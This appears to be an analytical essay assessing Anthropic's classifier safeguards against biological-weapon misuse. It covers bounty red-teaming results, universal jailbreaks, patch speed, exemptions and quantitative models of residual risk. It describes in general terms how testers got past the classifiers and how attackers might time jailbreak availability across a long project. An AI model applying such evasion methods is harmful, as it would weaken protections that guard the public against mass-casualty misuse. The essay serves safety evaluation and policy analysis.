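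Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The only high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail the undefended model gave, whereas four attacks on the first design had done so.

Testers found only one vulnerability in the final system, so it is hard to be sure how much it improves on the others. At the first design's rate in the table, they would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and by chance would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for the new approach in general is stronger, because the three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first design's rate. For the last two designs, however, Anthropic replaced half the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave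 testers sample questions with their marking schemes. Those changes probably made the testers more effective, so the last two designs may be better than the comparison suggests.

According to a footnote in the paper, however, expert red-teamers working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak of the final system, but the programme participants' failure to find one had not been a reliable sign that the previous version was secure.

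The gains in computing efficiency and convenience are clearer. Anthropic says the newer version adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the version in the first paper. It also reports an 87% fall in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 87% figure is generous, because in the newer paper's own comparison the first design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which would make the fall about a third.

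A refusal rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000. Most people never ask about toxins or viruses, so the rate is higher for scientists who do. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Jailbreaks and a long project

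A partly successful jailbreak may be of little use to someone who needs good answers to many questions in a row. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a project with N steps, all of which must succeed. They assume a person has a 95% chance of completing a step with an answer as detailed as the helpful-only model's, and a 50% chance with an answer half as detailed.

Their best tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. The model therefore assumes that an attacker facing the classifiers has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. The average chance of completing a step is then:

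0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the project is that figure raised to the power N. The table below is calculated from the paper's assumptions and includes some cases the paper does not consider.

| Project | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 95% | 77% | 1.2 |
| 10 steps | 60% | 7% | 8 |
| 50 steps | 8% | 0.0002% | 36,000 |
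| 50 steps, one retry at each | 88% | 7% | 13 |
| 50 steps, two retries at each | 99% | 54% | 1.8 |

The paper's own median reduction for 50 steps is about 100,000-fold. It was calculated by random sampling, so it may differ from the result of dividing one average by another. The exact number matters little because it is so sensitive to the assumptions. If the chance per step were 75% instead of 77%, the ratio in the third row would be about 136,000.

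Retries make a far greater difference. Suppose the person notices every failed step and can try it once more with a new answer from the model. If s is the chance of completing a step on a single attempt, the chance with one retry is 1 − (1 − s)². It rises from 95% to 99.75% without classifiers, and from 77% to about 94.7% with them. Over 50 steps, the factor by which classifiers reduce the chance of success falls from 36,000 to about 13. A second retry lowers it to about 1.8.

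These retry figures hold only if each retry gives the person a fresh chance of a detailed answer. If a question that produced a partial answer once always produces one, the ratio after one retry is about 190. A novice may also not notice that a step has gone wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study, people using models were right less than half the time when they felt completely certain. Laboratory retries also take time and materials. The classifiers' real benefit against a long project could therefore be almost anywhere between the extremes in the table.

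Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative and list several of these problems themselves. Real steps depend on one another and vary in difficulty, the success rates are rough guesses, and a non-expert could recover from some mistakes by asking further questions. They also think the model overstates what attackers could get from the system, because it treats the best of more than a hundred testers as typical, those testers had feedback on their answers, and the grading was imperfect. The team found that many of the highest-scoring reports had exploited the grading more than any weakness in the classifiers.

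The model also leaves out other sources of help. Someone who gets half an answer from Claude can look for the rest in a textbook or ask another chatbot. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, more than half of the participants with only internet access learned to grow human cells, so a blocked answer does not necessarily stop a project.

### Attackers and questions outside the tests

The testers were willing to report what they found for a few thousand dollars. Someone planning mass murder might work longer, keep a jailbreak secret, or buy one from someone who didn't want to deal with Anthropic. In the first programme, testers earned the full reward for a question once an answer was half as detailed as the helpful-only model's, so they had no financial reason to seek a better one. Many jailbroken answers were worse than those of an unprotected model, but a more persistent attacker might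 have improved them.

Real attackers could also be less capable than the testers. Many of the participants were experienced at jailbreaking, which is a different skill from biology or chemistry, and few people planning to make a weapon are likely to be good at both. Attackers would also have to avoid monitoring and account bans, which the tests did not include. We therefore cannot tell from the results whether p for the average attacker is higher or lower than the testers' success rates.

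The results also depend on which questions were asked. In the first programme, only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. Someone whose project depended on the easier kind of question would find the classifiers much weaker than the overall result implies. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing with the questions that a real attacker would need answered. They deliberately chose questions that were not themselves hazardous, which is sensible for a programme with hundreds of outsiders but makes the test less realistic. All the questions were also set in advance and asked in an ordinary chat, so the results may not apply to other ways of using the model.

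The definition of success, a single universal jailbreak, also leaves out some dangerous cases. When Anthropic announced the first results, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he was disappointed with this goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Anthropic has said that the protections it introduced in May 2025 do not aim to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions. That choice follows from its view that a non-expert would need help for weeks or months.

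In a newer draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, Anthropic counts breadth as only one of four factors. The others are how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The company can also raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if a single output is dangerous enough. The same reasoning could apply to a skilled biologist who is missing one piece of a project. For that person, the first row of the table applies, and on the paper's assumptions the classifiers lower the chance of success only from 95% to 77%.

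## Claude Opus 4: what remains after a jailbreak

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic sold with classifiers against biological weapons. Testers had already found a few jailbreaks that might work on it, so Anthropic could not claim that nobody would get a forbidden answer. In its safeguards report that month, it made the narrower argument that a person trying to build a weapon would rarely have a good enough jailbreak for long enough. The public version of the report omits details of the threat modelling but gives the main steps of the argument and much of the evidence.

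### The argument of May 2025

Anthropic starts from the premise that a non-expert would need help for weeks or months, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's answers accurate and detailed. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak "highly effective", and adds that jailbreaks vary in how broadly they work and in the quality of the answers they allow.

According to Anthropic, anyone can find many universal jailbreaks for most models without classifiers by searching the internet. The company set out to end this for Claude Opus 4. It claims that good universal jailbreaks are now hard to find, that the ones people do find usually make the model's answers worse, and that it can quickly notice and fix any that become public. In the formula for residual risk, scarcer jailbreaks and quick fixes lower p, the chance of sustained help, while worse answers lower Δ, the gain from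 that help.

Anthropic's safeguards aim to prevent only the harm beyond what an attacker could have caused with the tools available in 2023. Anthropic says they need not stop every attempt or block every unlikely path.

### Seven routes to sustained help

Anthropic lists seven "threat variants", ways someone might still get help for weeks. It worries most about a universal jailbreak that is already public, because that would be the easiest route without the classifiers.

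An attacker might instead find a universal jailbreak without help, or buy one on the black market. Anthropic thought both unlikely, because its paid testers and the many hobbyists who post jailbreaks online would probably find the same weakness soon afterwards. A seller would also have to avoid every customer who might report the jailbreak for a reward, and buying one would add to the attacker's risk of being caught.

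A fourth route is to misuse the exemption given to vetted customers, either by becoming one or by stealing a customer's access key. Two more routes begin with stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The thief could then run the model privately without safeguards, or make it available to others. The seventh is to ask innocent-looking questions whose answers are dangerous when combined.

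Anthropic dismisses this last route because it designed the classifiers to block it. That intent doesn't show that the classifiers succeed, and later testing of the same kind of classifier found attacks in which the question and the answer each looked harmless. Anthropic also gives no probabilities for the six routes it considers less likely, and several small chances can add up. For illustration, if each route independently had a 3% chance of being open to a given attacker, the chance that at least one was open would be about 17%.

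All seven variants on the list assume that the attacker needs sustained help and wants the kind of weapon that the classifiers cover. Anthropic says its protection is weaker where either assumption fails. It considers such cases less likely than those on the list, but is uncertain.

### How hard good jailbreaks are to find

The public challenge had tested a stricter system than the one guarding Claude Opus 4. Anthropic relied more on automated tests for the classifiers it was about to release. It combined 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak methods to make 10,000 attempts, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked 98.3% of a collection of attacks that had drawn detailed answers in earlier testing. The older system from the first red-teaming programme blocked 93.1% of those attacks.

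These results are good, but they come from old, recorded attacks, which cannot adapt to a new defence. Human testers who could adapt their attacks found several methods that extracted some information from the new system. Anthropic says most of the answers were badly degraded, though "this has varied", and that it had effective fixes for all of the methods.

Some independent evidence suggests that jailbreaking has become harder. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Davies compares two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, and needed over seven hours for the second. He attributes the difference more to developers' deliberate investment, for example in separate classifiers, than to better judgement by the models themselves. On one model,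 jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful requests.

Davies does not name the models, and he calls time a rough measure, but his team has jailbroken every model it has tested. Seven hours may be a serious obstacle to a novice, who lacks the team's methods and experience, but it is only one working day for a specialist. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that British and American government testers have also found universal jailbreaks tailored to the company's defences. They produced one of these by improving a less effective jailbreak, so even a weak jailbreak may be developed into a universal one.

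None of these tests measures how much harm the added difficulty prevents. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says in an update on risk management that the effectiveness of current safeguards in general is often uncertain and variable over time.

### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

A weak jailbreak may get past the classifiers and still produce poor answers. In the public challenge, an automatic grader gave points for details that often appear in a helpful-only model's answers. On seven of the eight questions, the average jailbroken answer that passed scored between 59% and 75% of the helpful-only average. On the other question, the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points, slightly above the helpful-only average of 4.4.

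Testers had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed, which Anthropic says probably explains much of the gap. The scores support that explanation, since the average passing answer was within 0.2 points of the pass mark on six of the eight questions. The comparison therefore reflects where Anthropic set the pass mark more than the best answers these jailbreaks could produce.

Anthropic also ran a small trial, which tested the question more directly. It recruited 24 people with a background in science or engineering but no experience in biology, and asked each to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. They had up to 16 hours, spread over two or three days, and worked in three groups of eight:

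| Group | Tools | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | Search tools | 2 days | Baseline |
| Helpful-only model | Model without safeguards | 2 days | Significantly better than both other groups |
| Jailbreak | Safeguarded model, with a tool that applied a working jailbreak | 3 days | No significant difference from internet only |

An expert red-teamer developed the jailbreak, so the participants did not have to find one. The jailbreak group got the extra day because of technical problems at the start. Anthropic checked that people in this group could get virology answers through the tool, and helped anyone who reported errors. People with extensive biosecurity experience then graded the plans using a scoring guide written beforehand. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak had made the model much less useful, but warned against assuming that every jailbreak would do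 the same.

### What 24 people can show

The trial gives fairly good evidence that people did worse with the jailbreak than they would have with the helpful-only model. In a standard comparison of two groups of eight, the averages must differ by about 1.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average) to be statistically significant. The helpful-only group's lead was large enough to be significant, even though the jailbreak group had an extra day.

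The lack of a significant difference between the two groups is much weaker evidence that the jailbreak gave no help at all. With eight people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is about 1.5 standard deviations or larger. It would miss a true difference of one standard deviation more than half the time.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives scores from a trial with a very similar design to the jailbreak trial. People with the internet alone averaged 25%, and people using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%, plus or minus 13 points. If the 13 points are the standard deviation, and scores in the jailbreak trial varied about as much, a jailbreak that preserved half of the 38-point gain would have produced a significant difference about three times in four. One that preserved a third would have done so less than half the time.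 The jailbreak trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a jailbreak that keeps most of the model's benefit, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The group's members had to use an unfamiliar tool that had caused problems, which could also have lowered their scores even if the answers were good. A real attacker might face similar inconvenience, but would have more than three days to get used to it. Anthropic does not say whether the markers knew which group had written each plan.

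The choice of jailbreak matters even more. Attackers will use the best jailbreak available to them, so the result for one example doesn't set an upper limit on how useful a jailbroken model's answers can be. The usefulness that remains also depends on the model behind the classifiers. If a jailbreak removes half the value of an answer, what remains of a much better answer may still be useful. Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026.

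Someone with a good plan still has much to do before they have a weapon. In the trial reported later, every participant with unrestricted access to Claude Opus 4 still made at least one critical error. Their average score was 2.53 times that of the internet group, slightly below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set for stronger protection.

### How fast repairs work

To test its fixes, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the first red-teaming programme into two halves by date. It retrained a classifier on machine-written variations of the attacks in the earlier half. The success rate of attacks in the later half then fell from 11% to 0.53%.

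Dividing the prompts by date was sensible, because developers in practice also have to learn from past attacks and defend against later ones. But both halves came from the same programme, in which testers pursued the same ten questions and may have kept refining the same ideas. A wholly different kind of attack would be a harder test.

Retraining also raised the share of harmless questions that the system wrongly flagged, from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of advanced biology questions. Anthropic thought it could reverse this increase by training on more examples of harmless biology.

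Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two. Deploying it could add days. Computing time is therefore a small part of the delay in this type of repair.

### One day in five or ten

Based on all this, Anthropic roughly estimated that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". A person searching online could therefore find one on at most 10% to 20% of days.

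Anthropic shows no calculation behind this figure, and what it implies depends on how long each jailbreak lasts. If Anthropic repairs each one within a day, the estimate allows a new public jailbreak every five to ten days. If repairs take ten days, it allows only one every 50 to 100 days. These two cases would affect someone working on a 60-day project very differently.

The table below compares them using a simple model that divides the 60 days into equal periods. In the model, each period independently has a 10% to 20% chance that a jailbreak works throughout it.

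| How long each jailbreak lasts | Chance of help on all 60 days | Chance of help on at least 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Practically zero | 95% to over 99.9% |
| 10 days | 0.0001% to 0.006% | 47% to 74% |
| 30 days | 1% to 4% | 19% to 36% |
| 60 days | 10% to 20% | 10% to 20% |

If the person needs help every day, the estimate is very reassuring as long as repairs are fast. At most about one project in 15,000 would have uninterrupted help if repairs take no more than ten days, but as many as one in five could if they take two months.

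If three days of help are enough, almost everyone will get enough under the same estimate. The 60-day project will include an average of six to 12 days with a working jailbreak, and when these are scattered, very few people will get fewer than three.

Quick repairs are still worthwhile because they reduce the total number of days on which a jailbreak works. Suppose a new jailbreak appears every 50 days on average. Cutting the repair time from ten days to one reduces the share of days with a working jailbreak from 20% to 2%, and the chance of getting three days of help from 74% to about 12%. But the chance of getting at least one day of help is still about 70%.

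Most projects would probably fall between these extremes. A person could save up questions and ask dozens of them on the next day that a jailbreak works. If the person got stuck ten times and waited an average of four to nine days each time for a new one-day jailbreak, the 60-day project would take 100 to 150 days. Some people would give up, and a longer project is easier to detect, but for a patient person the main effect would be delay.

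All these calculations assume that the person learns of each jailbreak before Anthropic repairs it. Like the estimate, they leave out private jailbreaks. They also depend on what counts as "highly effective", and Anthropic admits that it is often unclear whether a jailbreak degrades answers enough to fall outside the definition. In 2026, Anthropic wrote about its draft severity scale for cyberattacks that there was still no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Two careful observers could therefore disagree about whether a highly effective jailbreak had been available on a given day.

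### What Anthropic had learned by February 2026

Nine months later, the record on public jailbreaks was better than the estimate. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic said it knew of no public universal jailbreak for its classifiers since May 2025. At the estimated 10% to 20% availability, one would have been available on 18 to 36 days in any six months. The firms that Anthropic hires to watch private forums had not found one either, though Anthropic could not tell whether none existed or the firms had failed to reach the right places.

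Part of the reason may be that Anthropic pays people to report jailbreaks privately. By February the top reward had risen to $45,000, more than 100 people a month were taking part, and each had to sign a confidentiality agreement. This is a useful safeguard because it keeps the reported jailbreaks from the public. But it also makes the lack of public jailbreaks a poor guide to how many people could find one.

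Repairs went less well. Testers had continued to find jailbreaks privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, but it said they "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It published no repair times. The delay is a problem for the May 2025 argument, which relied on fast repairs. The table above shows how much protection over a long project depends on repair speed.

Anthropic had also reduced its emphasis on offline monitoring because it had not found the results useful enough for deciding what to do. The safeguards report had presented such monitoring as a possible way to identify jailbreaks in use. Rewards and outside testing can reveal a weakness, but not whether a particular customer has been exploiting it for a month. With less monitoring, a person who keeps a jailbreak private has a better chance of using it throughout a project.

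In 2025 the company thought it unlikely that an attacker would find a universal jailbreak and keep it private for long. In 2026 it called this "plausible", but pointed out that extensive testing had found only a limited number of universal jailbreaks. Many of these exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known jailbreak might also stop others that nobody had reported.

That reassurance depends on how thorough the testing is. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a review of the company's next report in August, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubts that even the institute is close to the limit of what is possible. If one government team finds weaknesses that a hundred people seeking rewards miss, another skilled team might also find such weaknesses and not report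 them.

Exemptions had become a larger concern too. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 users without the classifiers, and Anthropic was willing to exempt any number of authorised US government users with security clearances. A few hundred other people had exemptions. Since November 2025 Anthropic had approved individual employees at large organisations instead of whole organisations. It still considered misuse of an exemption unlikely, "though not implausible", and expected to grant more.

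Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It raised that rating to "low" after finding contractor traffic that had run without classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

### One answer or many

The argument depends on an attacker needing help for weeks. In February 2026 Anthropic still expected ongoing advice to help an attacker far more than a single conversation would, but it still had doubts. It added that its classifiers are also meant to block requests for brief guidance.

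thezvi agrees that sustained help probably adds more risk. His objection is that making a weapon involves a series of bottlenecks, and a particular attacker might be stuck at only one or a few of them. A single conversation could remove such an obstacle. He also disputes Anthropic's suggestion that the models' poor strategic judgement limits what anyone could get from a single conversation, since an attacker may lack a specific fact and have no need of strategy.

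The objection is strongest for skilled people, who may know exactly what is missing and can judge whether the answer makes sense. A novice may not know which question to ask, and new problems will appear after the first is solved. In the eight-week laboratory trial, most novices failed at molecular cloning even with models available throughout. Anthropic's premise is more plausible for novices, who were also the focus of its original capability threshold. By mid-2026, however, the company was more worried about well-resourced attackers, and a premise about novices gives little reassurance about them.

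In Anthropic's own planning trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards for two days wrote plans that scored more than twice as high as those of the internet group. Two days is much longer than a single conversation but far shorter than weeks or months. The critical errors in those plans might have become apparent only in the laboratory, where correcting them could have required more help.

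The laboratory trial cannot show whether longer access to a model helps more, because everyone in the model group had access for all eight weeks. Participants who used the model more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Extra help might add little, or a real benefit could be hidden because people who are struggling tend to ask more questions. A better test would randomly give some participants a model for one day and others for the whole project, then compare their laboratory work.

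## Putting numbers on the remaining harm

Anthropic estimated how often a good jailbreak for Claude Opus 4 would be available, but it did not convert that estimate into expected deaths. Doing so requires testing models and also guessing how many people would try to build a weapon, how long they would keep trying, and how far they would get. Researchers, forecasters and Anthropic have since made such guesses in four ways. The results are very uncertain, but they show which unknowns matter most and what a safeguard would have to achieve to be worth its cost.

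### Turning testers' effort into risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) start from the extra time an attacker needs because of safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an imaginary developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer has to show that the expected harm from novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, stays below a chosen limit.

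The developer first asks specialists to write a set of requests like those a real project would need. Paid testers then try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester has gotten answered after each hour of work. An answer earns partial credit if it is less helpful than the unprotected model's. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them but leaves the account open, because a ban would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. It then adds the time that a separate team needed to get around a ban to the tester's time.

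The next step converts those hours into a delay. Suppose that a person with the unprotected model would make Q useful requests a day, and that E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Then:

days needed for r requests = r/Q + E(r)

In the paper's example, specialists judge that a novice would not benefit from more than three answers a day, so a project that needs 270 answers would take 90 days without safeguards. If the testers' results imply that evading the safeguards adds another 90 days of work, the project would take 180 days. Somebody willing to spend four months would finish with the unprotected model but give up with the protected one.

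The developer can then calculate the risk:

risk = a × D × average chance of success

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D the damage from a successful one. The average covers everyone who tries, allowing for how long each is willing to continue. The developer does this once for a world with the protected model and once for a world without it, and the difference is the harm that the model adds. (The printed formula for the world without the model uses the unprotected model's success curve, which appears to be a slip.)

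The estimate changes after release because many more people can look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the testers keep searching, including for jailbreaks that others have posted or sold. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

One simulation tested whether responding within a month is fast enough if the safeguards fail suddenly and completely. Attackers start at random times, a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen day, and from then on everyone progresses as fast as they would with the unprotected model. In this example, a developer that responds within a month acts before the risk exceeds the limit, which takes three months because even people with full access need time to finish.

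That reassurance depends on assumptions that could easily fail. The simulation assumes that a public jailbreak does not attract new attackers and that the hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours, whereas Anthropic's fixes often take days or longer. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the safety case is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause great harm, and they leave very fast attacks as an open problem.

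The paper demonstrates a method and does not estimate the risk from any real model. The UK AI Security Institute, which worked on the paper, presents the method in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one possible route from test results to release decisions. Red-teaming can supply E(r), but specialists have to estimate how many people try, how long they persist and how their chance of success grows with time. Persistence is probably the weakest of these inputs, because a delay reduces harm only if people give up. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs.

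### Counting possible attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, supplies numbers for many of these unknowns. Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. He considers one threat, an individual or a group of up to five people who make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. His calculation multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × success at the remaining steps × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

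The number of people includes only those who could afford the equipment. "Remaining steps" covers everything between being able to make a virus in an ideal laboratory and releasing it, including getting materials and avoiding the police. Righetti compares today's risk with a scenario without safeguards in which AI raises science graduates' laboratory success rate by ten percentage points and helps people write workable attack plans.

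| Input | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success, today → with AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Success at the remaining steps | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Share who try each year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of total risk (calculated from the rows above) | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

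Righetti labels the third row of his tables as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but his formula uses it as the share who succeed. His summary also gives 33% for the two larger groups, while the detailed tables use 26%, which fits his results better.

He estimates that a release has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. In his simulations, which draw each input at random from a range, the annual chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% today and 1.05% in the AI scenario. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. With each life valued at $8.75 million, a figure based on US government practice, the additional deaths represent a loss of about $100 billion a year.

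Most of today's risk comes from the small group of trained biologists, while most of the risk in the AI scenario comes from science graduates. Better laboratory work accounts for only part of the increase in risk. Righetti also assumes that twice as many people outside the trained group would try if they knew AI could help them. If the share who try stayed the same, the table's inputs would give an annual chance of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on a guess about motivation, which no laboratory trial can test. Clymer and colleagues' calculation leaves this effect out, because it lets AI change only how much time an attempt takes.

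The ten-point gain in the laboratory is also an assumption. Hong and colleagues' best estimate was a gain of about a third in completing all the core tasks. If the two less trained groups in Righetti's calculation gained that much and nothing else changed, the annual chance would rise only from 0.16% to about 0.18%.

His headline death tolls may understate the expected harm for a different reason. They are medians, so half of his simulations gave a lower number and half a higher one, and a few very bad outcomes can raise the average far above the median. His range for today is 146 to 35,000 deaths a year. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for a product of several uncertain factors, the average is about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year. The same correction raises the AI scenario from 14,000 to nearly 60,000. The average is the better figure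 for deciding whether to pay for a safeguard, because it fully counts rare disasters.

Righetti combined the calculation with expert judgement in two stages. He chose the inputs using case studies, interviews and a large forecasting survey. Six specialists and five superforecasters then read a draft and spent about five hours making their own estimates. They gave a range for each input, saw the result the formula produced, and could then give a different figure as their final "all things considered" answer. Afterwards they read a summary of one another's reasons and could revise their estimates.

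This procedure lets a specialist reject the formula's answer when it seems implausible, while still showing where people disagree. The reviewers' median forecasts were similar to Righetti's but somewhat lower in the AI scenario, at a 0.6% annual chance and 8,000 expected deaths. This agreement gives his estimates only limited support, because the reviewers had read his reasoning first and may have stayed close to his numbers. Some individual ranges did not overlap. Taken separately, the specialists' median chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, but their median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Medians from separate questions may be inconsistent with each other, so combining them in a single calculation is unsafe.

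Righetti considers the number of people and the severity of epidemics his best-supported inputs. He has much less evidence on how many people would try and whether a virus they could make would spread. The inputs in the table imply fewer than three attempts a year worldwide, so a few unknown individuals could change the result a great deal.

### How much delay is worth

Righetti's estimates of how long people would persist can fill the largest gap in the safety case. Of those who spend at least one month on an attempt, he estimates that 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. He based these figures on terrorist plots and a survey, then checked them against how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The figures are rough, but they imply that about half of the remaining people give up each time the required time doubles.

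Safeguards would therefore have to double the length of a project to halve the number of people who finish it. The successful participants in Anthropic's public challenge each needed about 50 hours to beat the classifiers, or a little over a working week. Adding that time to a three-month project reduces the number who finish by only about 9%, if the jailbreak keeps working until the project ends. If patches force each person to find ten such jailbreaks, the search takes about 12 weeks and the number who finish falls by nearly half.

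These calculations are for a skilled jailbreaker working alone and omit the time the model saves. If evasion takes longer than the model saves, a sensible attacker would stop using the model, and the safeguards would have removed all of its uplift.

### Asking experts directly

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, relied mostly on direct estimates instead of arithmetic. They asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether or not a lone attacker was responsible. Participants then estimated how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities, and if governments and companies adopted certain protections.

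The Forecasting Research Institute's memo of the same title gives the specialists' median answers:

| Condition | Annual chance of such an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

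In the third case, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk. The specialists expect the two protections together to cut this increase to 0.1 points, a reduction of about 90%. If an epidemic of this size killed 2.5 million people on average, as Righetti assumes for a slightly broader class of epidemics, the protections would prevent about 21,000 expected deaths a year, and AI would still add about 2,500.

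The 0.4% figure depends on more than classifiers. The condition on AI companies also required leading models to be proprietary, so that nobody could download one and remove its safeguards. The other condition required companies that make DNA to screen both customers and orders. Because the figure combines these measures, it does not show how much of the fall comes from protection against jailbreaks alone.

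The weakest input is the specialists' judgement about a situation nobody has seen. They were told to assume that the protections were in place, and they did not measure how well safeguards work or predict whether a particular classifier would work. Their answers to the "if" questions may also reflect other things they expect in a world where AI reaches such abilities. Such a world might have better biological design software or more people interested in attacks, and removing one chatbot would not remove those risks.

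Forecasters' record on related questions is a reason to treat their risk estimates with caution. Most expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. The forecasters had estimated that the risk would be five times higher, at 1.5%, if AI reached that level. The risk may really have risen that much, or a troubleshooting test may be a weaker guide to the risk of attacks than the specialists thought.

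Later evidence slightly favours the second. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The superforecasters had also predicted those results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts had. This weakens the case for relying on the experts' median alone, though it doesn't establish which group is better at judging safeguards.

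Agreement between this study and Righetti's is not independent confirmation either. Righetti helped write both, and he used this survey to choose some of his inputs.

### DNA screening and other outside controls

In Righetti's formula, screening DNA orders makes every group less likely to succeed at the remaining steps, with or without AI. That includes the trained biologists who account for most of today's risk.

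Suppose that classifiers remove 90% of the risk that AI adds, and that screening halves everyone's chance of success at the remaining steps. With the inputs in Righetti's table, the annual chance of an epidemic is 1.14% with AI and neither protection. Classifiers alone reduce it to 0.26%, screening alone to 0.57%, and both together to 0.13%, which is below the 0.16% chance without AI. The specialists in Williams and colleagues' study were less optimistic. They estimated that even with both protections, the risk would remain slightly above the starting risk.

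The benefit of screening depends on how many suppliers take part, and a legal requirement would bind only suppliers in the countries that adopt it. Screening also does not stop an attacker from making chemical weapons, which do not require DNA, or from stealing pathogens or collecting them from nature.

Other controls reduce different factors. Faster detection of an outbreak and better stocks of vaccines would lower the number of deaths. Police may find an illegal laboratory, although Righetti describes such discoveries as sporadic. Clymer and colleagues treat these measures separately from safeguards because they don't change how much effort a jailbreak takes. They reduce the damage from an attack or its chance of success, whether or not the attacker uses AI. If better government defences lower the overall risk, a developer therefore cannot credit its own classifiers with the reduction.

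### Anthropic's ranges for novel weapons

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers a different threat, from well-resourced groups that design something much worse than COVID-19. According to thezvi, the company estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given group attempts such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses or accidentally releases the weapon.

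Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives each group a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade. The overall estimates reported by thezvi range from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

The range is wide enough to affect almost any decision. Anthropic expects such a weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, which Righetti says caused about 20 million deaths. For a weapon that killed 200 million people, the low estimate gives 1,000 expected deaths a year and the high one 400,000. These estimates cover the whole threat, without isolating Claude's contribution or subtracting the harm that classifiers prevent.

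thezvi thinks the inputs are too low. If the groups include large states that believed they could succeed, he would expect many more than one in ten to try. He calls the range for use or release "crazy low", especially for accidents. He also asks how many groups Anthropic has in mind and how many attempts each can make, and points out that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. More generally, he distrusts a figure as low as 0.2% a year from a calculation whose inputs are so uncertain.

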